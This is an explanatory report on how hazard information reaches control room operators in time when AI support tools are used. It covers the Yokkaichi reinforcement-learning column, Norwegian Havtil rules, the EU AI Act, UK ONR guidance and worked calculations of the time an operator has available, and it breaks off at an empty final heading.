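# Getting hazard information to control room operators in time when AI support tools are used

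## Control rooms, their operators and the AI tools now used in them

In a control room, a handful of operators monitor and control an industrial plant such as a refinery, a power station or an offshore platform. They have to notice when something starts to go wrong and correct it before it causes an accident. AI software has begun to help them do this, and in a few plants it now adjusts some of the valves.

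Suppose an operator at a gas plant sees the pressure in a vessel climbing, and at the present rate it will reach its limit in six minutes. An AI tool gives the likely cause as a stuck valve on the gas outlet. The operator could cut the feed at once, but if the real fault is a broken pressure sensor, that would disrupt production unnecessarily. Checking the message for four minutes would leave two minutes to act. An AI tool can give operators more time by warning them earlier, but checking its messages can also use up that time.

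### From the sensor to the valve

A sensor on a vessel measures the pressure and sends the reading to the control system, the computers that run the process from moment to moment. The control system compares the reading with a target, called the setpoint, and opens or closes a valve to bring the pressure closer to it. Most of this happens automatically. The control system also sends the reading to the operator's display, and when the reading crosses a preset limit it raises an alarm, a signal alerting the operator to a deviation that needs a timely response. The operator can then change a setpoint or move a valve through the same system, and the sensors show whether that worked. The controller, the display and any AI tool that takes its data from the control system may therefore all depend on one sensor, and an error in that sensor would make all of them wrong.

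Lundteigen (2026), in *Control rooms, alarm and utility systems*, teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, says a control room usually has two or three operators or more. Their screens show an overview first and the detail underneath, and large wall displays let everybody see the same picture. Field operators walk the plant outdoors, and Lundteigen credits what they see, smell and hear with preventing many accidents. An AI tool that works from sensor data has no information about a smell of gas unless somebody enters it.

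A hazardous condition is a state of the process that can lead to an accident unless someone or something corrects it. Barriers are the measures that correct it. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a study by the assurance company DNV for Havtil, the Norwegian petroleum safety regulator, divides barriers into technical elements (equipment), organisational elements (people with defined roles and expertise) and operational elements (the actions those people must carry out). On this view, an operator who cuts the feed is part of a barrier, just as a relief valve is.

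A separate safety instrumented system backs up the control system. It has its own sensors and logic, and when a measurement passes a set limit, it brings the process to a safe state, usually by shutting down some or all of it. In the gas plant, it would act at the end of the six minutes whether or not the operator had understood what was happening.

What the operator knows matters partly because stopping is not always safe. Lundteigen points out that an interruption at the wrong moment can make a process upset worse, and that in an emergency shutdown the field devices that lose power stop reporting their status. Markussen and colleagues give the example of a floating drilling rig, where the systems that hold the rig in position and level must keep working. The other reason is that a safety instrumented system reacts only to what it measures. Where pressures, temperatures and loads are enough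 to define the safe region, the system can trip by itself, and a company can argue that it will trip if an AI controller strays outside that region. Some unsafe states do not show up in these measurements, so a person has to realise that something is wrong and press the shutdown button. Markussen and colleagues consider this arrangement much harder to prove safe, especially because software may not raise an alarm in an unfamiliar situation.

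### What the operator has to do

To return the plant to a safe state, the operator has to notice the deviation, diagnose its cause, decide what to do, act, and confirm that the action worked. When pressure is climbing, the operator may notice within seconds if the alarm is clear. Diagnosis can take minutes, because a stuck outlet valve, a surge in the feed and a faulty sensor may look the same on a single curve, so the operator has to call up other readings or send a field operator to look. Confirming is the easiest step to skip. A valve may not close when commanded, and an operator who moves on too early may find later that the pressure never stopped rising.

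The operator's knowledge of the process while doing all this is called situation awareness. The standard account, by the American engineer Mica Endsley, distinguishes three levels. At the first, the operator perceives the state of the process (the pressure is high and rising). At the second, the operator understands what that means (gas is coming in and cannot get out). At the third, the operator anticipates what will happen (the limit is six minutes away). The levels can fail separately, so an operator who reads every number correctly may still explain them wrongly.

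An AI message that gives the cause goes straight to the second level. When the message is right, this saves time. But it also leaves the operator with a conclusion and without the readings that would support it, which is a poor position from which to notice a mistake. (Long spells of automatic running can wear down all three levels, a problem in its own right.)

### What AI tools do with the operator's information

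An AI support tool is software that uses a learned or other AI-based model to detect, filter, diagnose, predict or recommend for the operator. The tool's function matters a good deal for safety, because each function takes over a different part of the operator's work and fails in a different way.

The most modest tools look for anomalies, which are readings that do not fit the usual pattern. At the Limerick nuclear plant in the United States, AI identified miscalibrated sensors before they caused costly cuts in power, according to *Nuclear's comeback needs a two-way power exchange with AI*, by the consultancy Verdantix. The plant's owner, Constellation Energy, is extending the pilot to its other plants, and Verdantix reports that the company expects to save $80 million over three years. Bad sensors are a sensible target because they give false readings to both the operator and other software.

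Other tools filter or rank alarms so that the operator sees the important ones when too many arrive at once. Control systems already do some of this with fixed rules. An AI version would have to determine, during an upset, which alarms the operator doesn't need. Nuclearn, an American company that sells AI to nuclear plants, has a similar product called Equipment AI. According to a company release that the forum user Marlin (2026) reposted in *Nuclearn Launches Equipment AI for Real-Time Alarm Diagnosis and Insight*, it combines sensor data, maintenance records and plant documents to explain an alarm. However, its users are engineers, and explaining an alarm is much safer than deciding whether the operator sees it.

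Diagnostic tools identify the fault behind the symptoms. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States have combined their diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, with generative AI to present the diagnosis in language that operators can understand quickly, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. This is research, and no plant uses it. Related tools estimate or predict a value that no instrument measures directly. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, sells one that calculates a concentration or a product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and shows how much each influenced the result. That description comes from Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and no human read before publication, so the details deserve some caution.

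A tool that recommends actions also takes on decision-making. The clearest example is an AI assistant that Equinor, the Norwegian oil and gas company, was developing for the control room and tested with real operators in a simulator. Jan Tore Ludvigsen, Equinor's head of organisational safety and human factors, recounts in Havtil's *AI on human terms* that the company ended the project before the assistant went into service because its decisions were not reliable enough. He gives no error rates, so we cannot tell how far short it fell.

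Other AI tools answer questions in ordinary language. NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant from the American company Atomic Canyon, searches a nuclear plant's enormous paperwork. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* lists procedures, maintenance history and engineering records among the material NIVA searches, and reports a six-month pilot before the launch. Such a tool affects the six minutes only indirectly. Finding the right procedure in seconds leaves an operator more time to follow it, but a wrong result uses up some of that time.

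With all of these tools, the operator or the ordinary controller still operates the valves. When AI is in the control loop, the AI system itself changes valves, setpoints or switches, and the operator supervises.

### A distillation column under AI control

The longest-running case of this is in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant that the chemical company JSR owned until April 2022 and ENEOS Materials has owned since. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and purifies it in a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The plant has to keep the liquid level in the tower steady while using as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as it can.

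Neither PID control nor advanced process control could handle the competing demands and the changes in the weather, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. PID, the standard industrial controller, corrects a valve according to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Advanced process control adds a model of how several variables affect one another.

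Yokogawa and the plant's engineers started work on an alternative in August 2020. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns to favour actions that score higher. To avoid experimenting on the real butadiene column, they built a simulator from plant data and trained the program on it. Engineers then reviewed its behaviour and trained it further if they found its actions hard to explain or the energy benefit unclear. For the next six months the AI only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

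The AI began controlling the valves only after that. It ran them continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and Control Global reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa (2022) announced the result that March and relayed comments from the plant that the load on operators had fallen. After about a year of further operation, ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40 per cent less steam than operators had used to hold the level by hand.

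The operators had doubts during the 35 days that the figures don't reflect. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. The moves were good, and the operators have since grown comfortable with them. But an operator may not be able to tell at first whether an unfamiliar move is good or bad, and these operators called to ask first even though they had the authority to stop the system.

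Operators could stop the AI safely because the engineers had left safeguards in place. Fixed rules limit what the AI may do, the existing alarms and automatic interlocks stay active, and operators can switch back to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa user conference in 2026 that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". He said the system had by then been in routine production for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

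That is a good record, but all of it comes from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa also sponsored the Control Global coverage. The accounts are hard to reconcile on whether the AI model had to be replaced after a shutdown. The 2023 announcement lists as a strength that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. According to Yokogawa's later account, a new version of the model started up in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two accounts may describe different shutdowns, but anyone assessing how well such a model handles plant changes would need to check. More important for operators, 35 days or four years without trouble cannot show how quickly they would notice a serious mistake by the AI.

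### How far use had come by late 2026

In a second, larger case, Yokogawa (2025) reported that several coordinated AI agents, built on the same algorithm, were controlling acid gas removal at Fadhili, a Saudi Aramco gas plant. The agents trained on a simulator and took over the process in three phases, while the plant's existing safety functions stayed in place. According to the first results, the process used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases), and operators intervened manually far less often. The detailed evaluation was still under way.

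AI control came to the Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia ten months after Markussen and colleagues set out what they expected for the petroleum sector. They expected AI to write documents and source code first, and soon to give advice on running and maintaining equipment. It would take on control functions, for example in drilling and lifting, in the longer term, but not safety functions in the near future. Control at Fadhili may have arrived sooner than they expected, but their reasoning holds up. Standards for safety functions are very strict, so AI would face a heavy burden of proof there. Standards for control functions are looser because a separate safety system is supposed to catch their failures, and advisory systems have few established standards of any kind, so AI is entering control rooms where standards are least strict.

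Equinor's practice fits that order. The company has more than 150 AI tools in its register, and Ludvigsen points to savings in maintenance and wide use in planning wells. He would keep machine learning out of the control systems until the company can document that it is reliable and that people can stay in control. ENEOS Materials evidently judged otherwise for its own plant, but the two positions are closer than they look because it gave the AI control of only two valves on one column, after half a year of checking, and kept a way to switch back.

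American nuclear plants are using AI for document work. Nearly all of the country's 94 operating reactors gained access to AI for their work processes in 2026 and most have started to use it, according to an IEEE Spectrum report summarised by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026). Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) dates the general release of the AI tool NIVA to August 2026. The software finds records and earlier solutions to similar problems, and drafts reports for regulators. People still make the decisions about running the reactor, and Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects this to continue for the foreseeable future.

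Nuclear regulators have been practising through a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, in which participants worked through a hypothetical case of AI that monitors a plant in real time. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, April 2026) reported the outcome. Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker Nvidia plan to go further and demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*.

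Chemical and gas companies can already buy a control system that includes AI functions as standard. Yokogawa released this version of its CENTUM system on 19 November 2026, as it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The AI now runs inside the controller that handles the ordinary loops. According to Le Fil IA, operators follow it from their usual station, as they would a PID loop. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. Each company that switches on the AI functions will have to decide whether its operators will first get anything like the six months of checking that operators had at Yokkaichi.

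## What the rules require of information and operators

Norwegian petroleum regulations set no separate requirements for AI in control rooms. A company that installs an AI support tool on an offshore platform must meet the same requirements as for any other display or alarm system, and the wording of the main ones dates from 2014. They are functional requirements, meaning they state what the company must achieve and let it choose how.

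### Information, alarms and people

Havtil's *§ 21 Human-machine interface and information presentation*, part of the Facilities Regulations, covers displays and controls on offshore facilities. The company must design them to reduce the risk of mistakes that could affect safety. Operators must be able to get the information they need and take the necessary actions simply and quickly. The information must be correct and easy to understand, and the systems that carry it must handle both normal and critical situations.

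At the gas plant with six minutes left, an easily understood message that the outlet valve is stuck would be wrong if the real fault were a broken sensor, and its clarity would make it more persuasive. Section 21 also puts information and action in the same sentence, so a company would have a weak defence if its operators understood the message perfectly but took so long to check it that they could no longer cut the feed in time. The requirement on critical situations also matters for AI, because a tool that gives one helpful message a day in steady running may give dozens in a few minutes when the plant is upset.

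Havtil's *§ 34a Control and monitoring system*, also part of the Facilities Regulations, contains the clearest requirement about time. Control and monitoring systems must warn of incidents, nonconformities and faults that matter for safety, and operators must be able to perceive the alarms and respond "within the time required for safe use of equipment, plants and processes". The provision sets no fixed limit in seconds or minutes. The limit depends on the process, so the company has to work out how much time there is between the first usable warning and the last moment at which an action still works.

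The guideline to section 34a recommends that alarm systems be able to suppress and reduce alarms, to spare control room staff mental stress during upsets and accidents. It also recommends ranking alarms by their importance for safety and by how quickly somebody must act. An AI filter can therefore serve a purpose that the regulator already supports. But if an operator has six minutes to respond to a pressure alarm and the filter holds it back for two, the company has to show that the remaining four are enough.

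Havtil's *§ 31 Monitoring and control*, in the Activities Regulations, requires the company to keep everything that matters for safe operation under control at all times. Control room staff "shall at all times be able to efficiently collect and process information" about these matters. According to the guideline, that information can include the status of safety systems, work in progress and any temporary measures that compensate for a weakness. An AI tool that reads only process data would miss some of this, such as a welding job near the vessel.

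The guideline to section 31 adds that the company shall not give these staff tasks that could impair their monitoring. It also recommends at least two people for monitoring and control in the central control room of a permanently manned facility. Both points matter when AI support tools are used, because a tool that reduces the workload makes it tempting to give operators other duties or to staff the room with one fewer operator.

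The Technical and Operational Regulations contain matching provisions for refineries, gas terminals and other petroleum plants on land. Havtil's *§ 21 Human-machine interface and information presentation* repeats the offshore text almost word for word and adds that the company must place, design and equip the control room to reduce the risk of mistakes. Havtil's *§ 33a Control and monitoring system* contains the same requirement on alarm timing as section 34a offshore.

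### What binds the company and what it may replace

The regulations bind the company, and the guidelines under each provision recommend ways to comply, often by naming an industry standard. For alarms, they name EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, and the standard NEK EN 62682. The company should adapt the performance limits in both documents to its own facility. For displays, Havtil names NORSOK S-002, a Norwegian industry standard on the working environment, and two series of European standards on ergonomics.

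Under Havtil's *§ 24 Use of recognised standards*, in the Framework Regulations, a company that follows a recommended standard can normally assume that it has met the requirement behind it. A company that chooses another solution must be able to document that it also meets the requirement. In the guidelines, "shall" repeats a legal duty, "should" marks the solution the authorities recommend, and "can" marks an equally acceptable alternative. Companies should avoid combining parts of different standards unless they can document an equivalent level of safety.

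Having two people in the control room is only a recommendation. A company could in principle use one operator and an AI tool, but it would have to document that this works as well as two people do. It would not have to show Havtil the documentation before making the change, so an inspector may learn of it only at an audit. This makes the quality of the company's own reasoning more important.

### Havtil's letter on AI

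On 21 May 2025 Havtil wrote to the oil companies, rig owners and onshore plants to explain how these rules apply to AI. The letter, *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), lists selected provisions in a table, with examples of how to apply each one. It creates no new duties. Havtil describes its purpose as guidance and presents it as information in the title of the Norwegian original, *Informasjon om oppfølging av kunstig intelligens (KI)* (2025).

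Havtil reads section 21 as requiring much more than its text states. When an AI system provides information, correct and accessible information includes the system's limitations and uncertainties, which the interface must communicate correctly and in a way users easily understand. People must also be able to supervise the system. Havtil asks for transparency and explainability in the interface but defines neither. Here, transparency means showing in real time what the AI system perceives, is doing and will do next, and explainability means giving the reasons for an output. Along with the diagnosis "stuck valve", the gas plant's tool would have to show the operator at least the tool's confidence level and whether the diagnosis depends on the pressure sensor.

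The letter addresses hazard information most closely under section 31, where Havtil quotes the duty to let staff collect and process information efficiently. It has no separate rule on the subject. Where a company uses AI in safety-related systems, users must be able to monitor and control safely and effectively at all times, and the company needs enough people with enough competence for the job. The duty to hold training and drills also covers users of AI systems. Havtil also wants users to know how a safety-related AI system behaves, because faults in its training, outdated data or differences between the training data and the plant may make its results wrong.

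Havtil's letter quotes the duty in Section 34a to warn of faults but leaves out the sentence about responding in time, and its only comment on the section concerns protection against cyberattacks. The timing requirement still applies to AI because the regulations do not distinguish between technologies. But a manager who read only the letter could miss the provision most relevant to whether an AI tool helps operators soon enough.

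The letter also covers decisions a company makes before operators see the tool. Users and employee representatives must have a chance to take part in developing and introducing it. The company must set test criteria that cover failures, hazards and accidents as well as normal operation, and how people, technology and organisation work together. If AI forms part of a barrier, the usual requirements for reliability and independence apply.

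Section 11 of the Framework Regulations may give an inspector the strongest argument. It requires a company that knows too little about the effects of a solution to choose one that reduces the uncertainty. Havtil states in the letter that the basis for decisions about safe use of AI in safety-related systems is limited, and that in many cases the technology is not sufficiently documented and reliable. Together, these points put the burden on the company that wants to use AI. It can't treat the lack of known accidents as evidence of safety, particularly since Havtil had yet to investigate any AI-related incident in the petroleum industry (Bergh, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*).

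### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI directly and sorts systems by risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI used this way in a power grid's control room clearly fits that description. The entry does not list oil production or chemical manufacture, so AI used to run a distillation column like the one at Yokkaichi would probably fall outside it. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, including some pressure equipment.

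For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires the supplier to provide instructions that cover the system's capabilities, accuracy, known limitations and means of human oversight. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to follow those instructions, monitor the system's operation, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

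As far as is appropriate and proportionate, Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, and be free to disregard or reverse an output and able to stop the system safely. A stop button is of limited use if operators doubt whether the situation justifies pressing it, as those at Yokkaichi did.

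Article 14 does not specify how quickly the overseer must be able to do all this. That hardly matters for a tool that screens job applications, but a control room operator might meet every item on the list and still finish too late. Section 34a is therefore the more demanding rule on this point.

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Norway is outside the EU, so the Act can bind companies there only through the European Economic Area agreement and a Norwegian law that gives it effect. The government put a draft law out for consultation in 2025. Until such a law is in force, an inspector on the Norwegian shelf must rely on the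 petroleum regulations.

Even so, the Act has clearly influenced Norwegian supervision. Bergh, who works at Havtil, says AI in safety-critical systems needs good data, documentation and logging, accuracy, robustness, transparency, human oversight and cyber security. This list nearly matches the headings of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

It is less clear whether the Act treats a purely advisory tool as high-risk. The argument that it does not starts from the Act's preamble, which describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety. On this argument, a tool that only suggests a diagnosis doesn't directly protect either, because the operator makes the decision and the safety instrumented system is the backup. The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those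 that only do preparatory work for a human assessment.

The argument for the wider reading relies on the Act's definition of a safety component, which also covers components whose failure endangers people or property. An alarm filter could do this by hiding a critical alarm, even though it doesn't control any equipment. The exemption is also hard to claim for a tool that materially influences decisions, and a diagnosis delivered with six minutes left to act is meant to influence a decision. The wider reading seems better for filters and for diagnoses that operators must act on quickly, but strained for a document search tool like NIVA. Calling a tool "advisory" doesn't settle whether it is a safety component, and a company would do better to ask what happens if the advice is wrong and the operator has no time to check it.

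### How the UK nuclear regulator treats operator support

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors much more specific advice in *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025), a guide to judging displays and controls in nuclear facilities. An appendix covers what ONR calls assistive systems, which take over or improve operator tasks such as detecting faults, diagnosing them and planning a response. ONR generally encourages their use, especially for long periods of monitoring and complex calculations, which people do badly. But it wants the company to ask whether it should use such a system, not merely whether it could.

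Where an assistive system might affect nuclear safety, the human should start or confirm every action it recommends. ONR rejects designs in which the system acts by itself unless somebody objects within a set time. The two designs are easy to confuse on a screen because both show a proposal and a button. But the design ONR rejects could move a valve without anyone's approval if the operator is busy with something else for two minutes.

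ONR uses a scale from the US nuclear regulator to describe such differences. Under "operation by consent", the system recommends and the operator approves. Under "operation by exception", the system carries out most control actions unless the operator intervenes. Yokkaichi moved from consent to exception after six months, which was defensible for two valves backed by separate safety systems. Under ONR's principle, a system that could affect nuclear safety would have stayed at consent.

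ONR differs most from the AI Act on operators taking over from automation. Article 14 relies on an overseer who can step in, whereas ONR cites experience from aviation to warn that people find it hard to act as a failsafe when automation goes wrong. Users should not have to respond rapidly when the assistive system fails, because they may need time to work out what the plant is doing. A failure of the system should not directly threaten safety. Where the safety case (the company's documented argument that the plant is safe) relies on the operator taking command, the operator must be able to do so in time.

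The guide also covers what the screen should show. When the system recommends something, inspectors may ask how it shows the options it rejected and how much better the chosen one is. They may ask how it shows uncertainty, for example when a sensor is offline, and how the recommendation might change if the sensor came back. They may also ask how easily the operator can choose a different option. ONR mentions that people can be reluctant to go against the system because of its warnings or the cost of a shutdown.

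ONR and Havtil are both concerned about operators' spare time. ONR wants companies to prove that an assistive system reduces operators' workload before giving them other work, because the other work can become their main focus. By that standard, the comments from Yokkaichi about a lighter workload would not be enough to justify giving the operators there other work.

All this is advice to inspectors and does not bind companies as a regulation would. ONR also admits that it cannot offer definitive guidance while research and operating experience are changing so fast. Still, the guide is specific enough for inspectors to use in a control room.

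### Are functional rules too vague for AI?

The functional rules use words like "quick", "efficiently" and "easy to understand", which two companies may interpret very differently. The standards that Havtil recommends for displays and alarms cover ergonomics and alarm systems in general, and none is specific to AI. A company could follow these standards, assume that it complies with the rules, and never examine how its AI tool fails.

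Havtil says the regulations are technology-neutral and already apply to AI. Lootz (2026) repeated this position in *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)* at a Havtil seminar on maintenance. The regulator's director general, Anne Myhrvold, was a little more guarded in Havtil's *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor*. She called the regulations "relatively applicable" as they stand and acknowledged that they may lack references to good norms and standards for AI.

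In a scenario from Bergh, an AI system on a drilling rig is meant to respond to a kick, a sudden flow of fluid from the rock into the well that can end in a blowout. The system fails to recognise the combination of readings that signals a kick because its training data contained too few unusual cases. Several Norwegian provisions cover this failure. They call for test criteria that include hazardous situations, correct information for the crew, and reliability in any system that forms part of a barrier. But none of them specifies how many kicks the training data should contain or how many the system may miss in testing. The company has to propose those numbers, and an inspector has little to compare them with.

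The rules cover AI, but critics are right that companies lack a recognised way to prove compliance. The open wording on timing is an advantage, because a fixed limit of, say, five minutes would be too long for some vessels and unnecessarily short for others, while "the time required" fits both. ONR's guide suggests that guidance can address detailed questions about AI while the rules stay technology-neutral, so Norway could fill much of the gap without rewriting its regulations.

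In its consultation on changes to the regulations, *Revidert høring av endringer i HMS-regelverket for petroleumsvirksomheten* (2026), Havtil proposes guidance under which qualifying a new technology includes producing evidence of how well users and the technology perform together. Its stated reason is that qualification also applies to software and AI. The proposals would also recommend IEC 63303, a standard for interfaces in process automation, and checks that people can do their tasks safely during normal operation, failures, hazards and accidents. Havtil wants to spell out these checks because the 2025 edition of NORSOK S-002 dropped the 2018 edition's validation requirements. The consultation set 1 October 2026 as the deadline for comments.

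Bergh reports that many AI developers and leaders are unfamiliar with major hazards and with the regulations, and better guidance won't help much if they don't read it. Bergh also reports that some project teams assume a human will step in if the AI fails. An inspector can test that assumption with the fairly simple questions in the table below, which come from the duties above. The questions from the AI Act are legal requirements only where and when the Act applies, and those from ONR are good practice from another industry.

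| Duty | Source | Question an inspector could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Let operators receive information and act on it quickly | Havtil, section 21 offshore; Havtil, section 21 onshore | How long does an operator take to get from the AI message to the readings behind it, and then to the right control? |
| Present correct information, including the AI's limits | Havtil, section 21, as applied in the 2025 letter | What does the operator see when a sensor that feeds the tool has failed? |
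| Design for critical situations | Havtil, section 21 offshore; Havtil, section 21 onshore | How many messages does the tool produce in a serious upset, and who has tried to work with them? |
| Give alarms in time for a response | Havtil, section 34a offshore; Havtil, section 33a onshore | If the tool filters or delays an alarm, how much time does the operator have left, and how did the company calculate it? |
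| Keep monitoring at all times | Havtil, section 31 | What other work have operators taken on since the tool arrived? |
| Have two people in the control room, or document an equally good solution | Havtil, guideline to section 31 | If one person now runs the room, what evidence shows that this works as well during an upset? |
| Train and drill the users | Havtil, 2025 letter | When did each operator last practise an upset in which the tool was wrong or unavailable? |
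| Test new technology in realistic conditions | Havtil, 2025 letter | Which failures and hazards did the tests include, and did operators take part? |
| Choose solutions that reduce uncertainty | Havtil, 2025 letter | What does the company not know about the tool, and which simpler solution did it consider? |
| Tell the user what the system can and cannot do | AI Act, Article 13 | Can the operator on shift name two situations in which the tool is unreliable? |
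| Enable people to override and stop the system | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | May the operator stop the AI without asking anyone, and has anyone done it? |
| Leave safety-related actions to the human | ONR | If the operator does nothing, does the system wait or act? |
| Avoid relying on a rapid takeover | ONR | What keeps the plant safe while the operator works out what the AI was doing? |
| Show uncertainty and rejected options | ONR | Which other causes did the tool consider, and what new reading would change its recommendation? |

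## Working out how much time the operator has

Norwegian petroleum rules require that operators be able to respond in time, but leave the company to work out how much time they have. Starting from the hazard, the company chooses the scenarios, finds when each one reaches its limit, lists what information the operator needs and where it comes from, estimates how long each step takes, and compares the total with the time available. A team that starts from the alarm instead will probably check whether operators notice it but may overlook whether that happens soon enough.

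### When the process reaches its limit

The scenarios come from the plant's hazard studies, in which engineers and operators go through the equipment piece by piece and ask what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a valve stuck. Only the scenarios in which the company counts on a person to act are relevant here. Each needs a measurable limit, such as the highest pressure the vessel is designed to take. If operators will use an AI tool, some scenarios should include a wrong answer from it, because the operator then has to deal with both the plant fault and the tool's error.

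Engineers call the time a process takes to become dangerous its process safety time. The standard for safety instrumented systems, IEC 61511, counts it from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, assuming that the safety function does nothing. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, describe how the engineering contractor Amec Foster Wheeler makes a first estimate:

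process safety time = (value at the limit − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

The engineers studied a distillation column with a pressure alarm at 0.9 bar and a design limit of 5.3 bar. If the pressure rose by half a bar a minute (an invented rate), it would reach the limit just under nine minutes after the alarm. Pressure seldom rises at a constant rate, so the engineers checked the estimate in a dynamic simulation, a computer model of how the unit behaves over time. They shut the valve at the top of the simulated column and timed the rise.

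In their formula, process safety time starts at the alarm, whereas in the standard it starts at the failure. If a valve sticks and the pressure takes four minutes to reach the alarm, a process safety time of twelve minutes by the standard's definition is only eight by theirs. Anyone who treats the "twelve minutes" in a design document as the operator's time is including four minutes before the alarm, when the operator doesn't know about the failure.

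Even the eight minutes are too many, because the action needs time to work. A feed valve takes a while to close, and the gas already in the pipe keeps arriving. With every time measured from the failure except the last, which is a duration, the formula is:

**time available = time to the limit − time to the first usable warning − time for the action to take effect**

ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, uses the same subtraction. The safety case must state when the plant alerts the operator and the latest time the safety system can start and still make the plant safe. The operator's available time is the difference between the two.

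In the formula, the operator has time available only if a usable warning arrives. Akintoye and Harrow recount that at the Buncefield oil depot in England, a level sensor on a tank failed and the high-level alarm never reached the operator. A separate switch that should have stopped the inflow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded. The operator had no time available, however slowly the tank filled, because no usable warning came.

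### What the operator must learn, and how long it takes

Task analysis breaks the operator's response into steps and records what the operator needs to know at each one and where that information comes from. In *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate asked for this analysis, and for sound human performance data to support any claim that operators will act on an alarm. When an AI tool is used, ONR expects the analysis to cover the tool and the operator working together. ONR also notes that operators spend effort on secondary tasks, such as moving between screens, so the analysis should include those.

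In an invented case, the gas outlet valve on a vessel sticks, and the pressure reaches its limit 12 minutes later. The ordinary alarm comes 4 minutes after the valve sticks, and cutting the feed takes 3 minutes to work.

| Step | What the operator must learn | Where from | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The pressure is high and rising | Alarm and pressure curve | 0.5 |
| Check the reading | The sensor is working | Second pressure sensor, on another screen | 1 |
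| Diagnose | Gas is coming in but not getting out | Inlet flow, outlet flow, valve position | 1.5 |
| Decide | The units upstream can cope if the feed stops | Procedure, or a colleague | 0.5 |
| Act | The feed valve is closing | Control display | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **4** |

The formula gives the operator 12 − 4 − 3 = 5 minutes to do 4 minutes of work. While the action takes effect, the operator has to confirm that the pressure is falling. If the feed valve jams, the operator has only the one spare minute to try something else.

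The figures in the last column should come from people doing the job. Analysts can begin by talking operators through the scenario at their screens, but a crew should then perform it, preferably in a simulator. NUREG-1852 (2007), the American nuclear regulator NRC's guidance on actions that operators take by hand after a fire, explains how to judge the result. An action is feasible if a crew can diagnose the need for it and finish it within the time available. To call it reliable, the company must also show that there is extra time to cover differences between crews and things the demonstration could not reproduce.

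NRC gives everyday examples of delay, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a radio that doesn't work. In a control room, the delay might be a phone call, a colleague away from the desk, or a run of other alarms that slows every step. People also differ in how they respond to time pressure. ONR wants the estimate to include time at the start for operators to finish what they were doing and make sense of the situation. It also recommends testing whether a small delay would make the response too late to work.

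An average doesn't show most of this variation. Suppose ten crews run the invented scenario in a simulator and take 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5, 3.5, 4, 4, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 minutes. The mean is 4 minutes, which is within the 5 available, but two of the ten crews are too late. Response times tend to be lopsided like this because there is a limit to how fast a crew can respond, while a crew that pursues the wrong diagnosis can lose many minutes.

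The median has the same weakness, since half the crews are slower than it by definition. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes how some nuclear methods build their timelines on a median response time, but calculating the chance that a crew will be too late also requires a figure for the spread. The company should compare the time available with the times of its slow crews. If it has only a few runs, it should assume that some crew is slower than any it has seen.

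These estimates also go out of date. The American standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (ANS, 2019) covers tracking the times as well as calculating and validating them. In its plan for reviewing changes to reactors, NRC calls for a human factors review when a change affects operators' workload or the timing of their work and could matter for safety. An AI tool that gives operators something new to check affects that timing.

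### What an AI warning adds and what it costs

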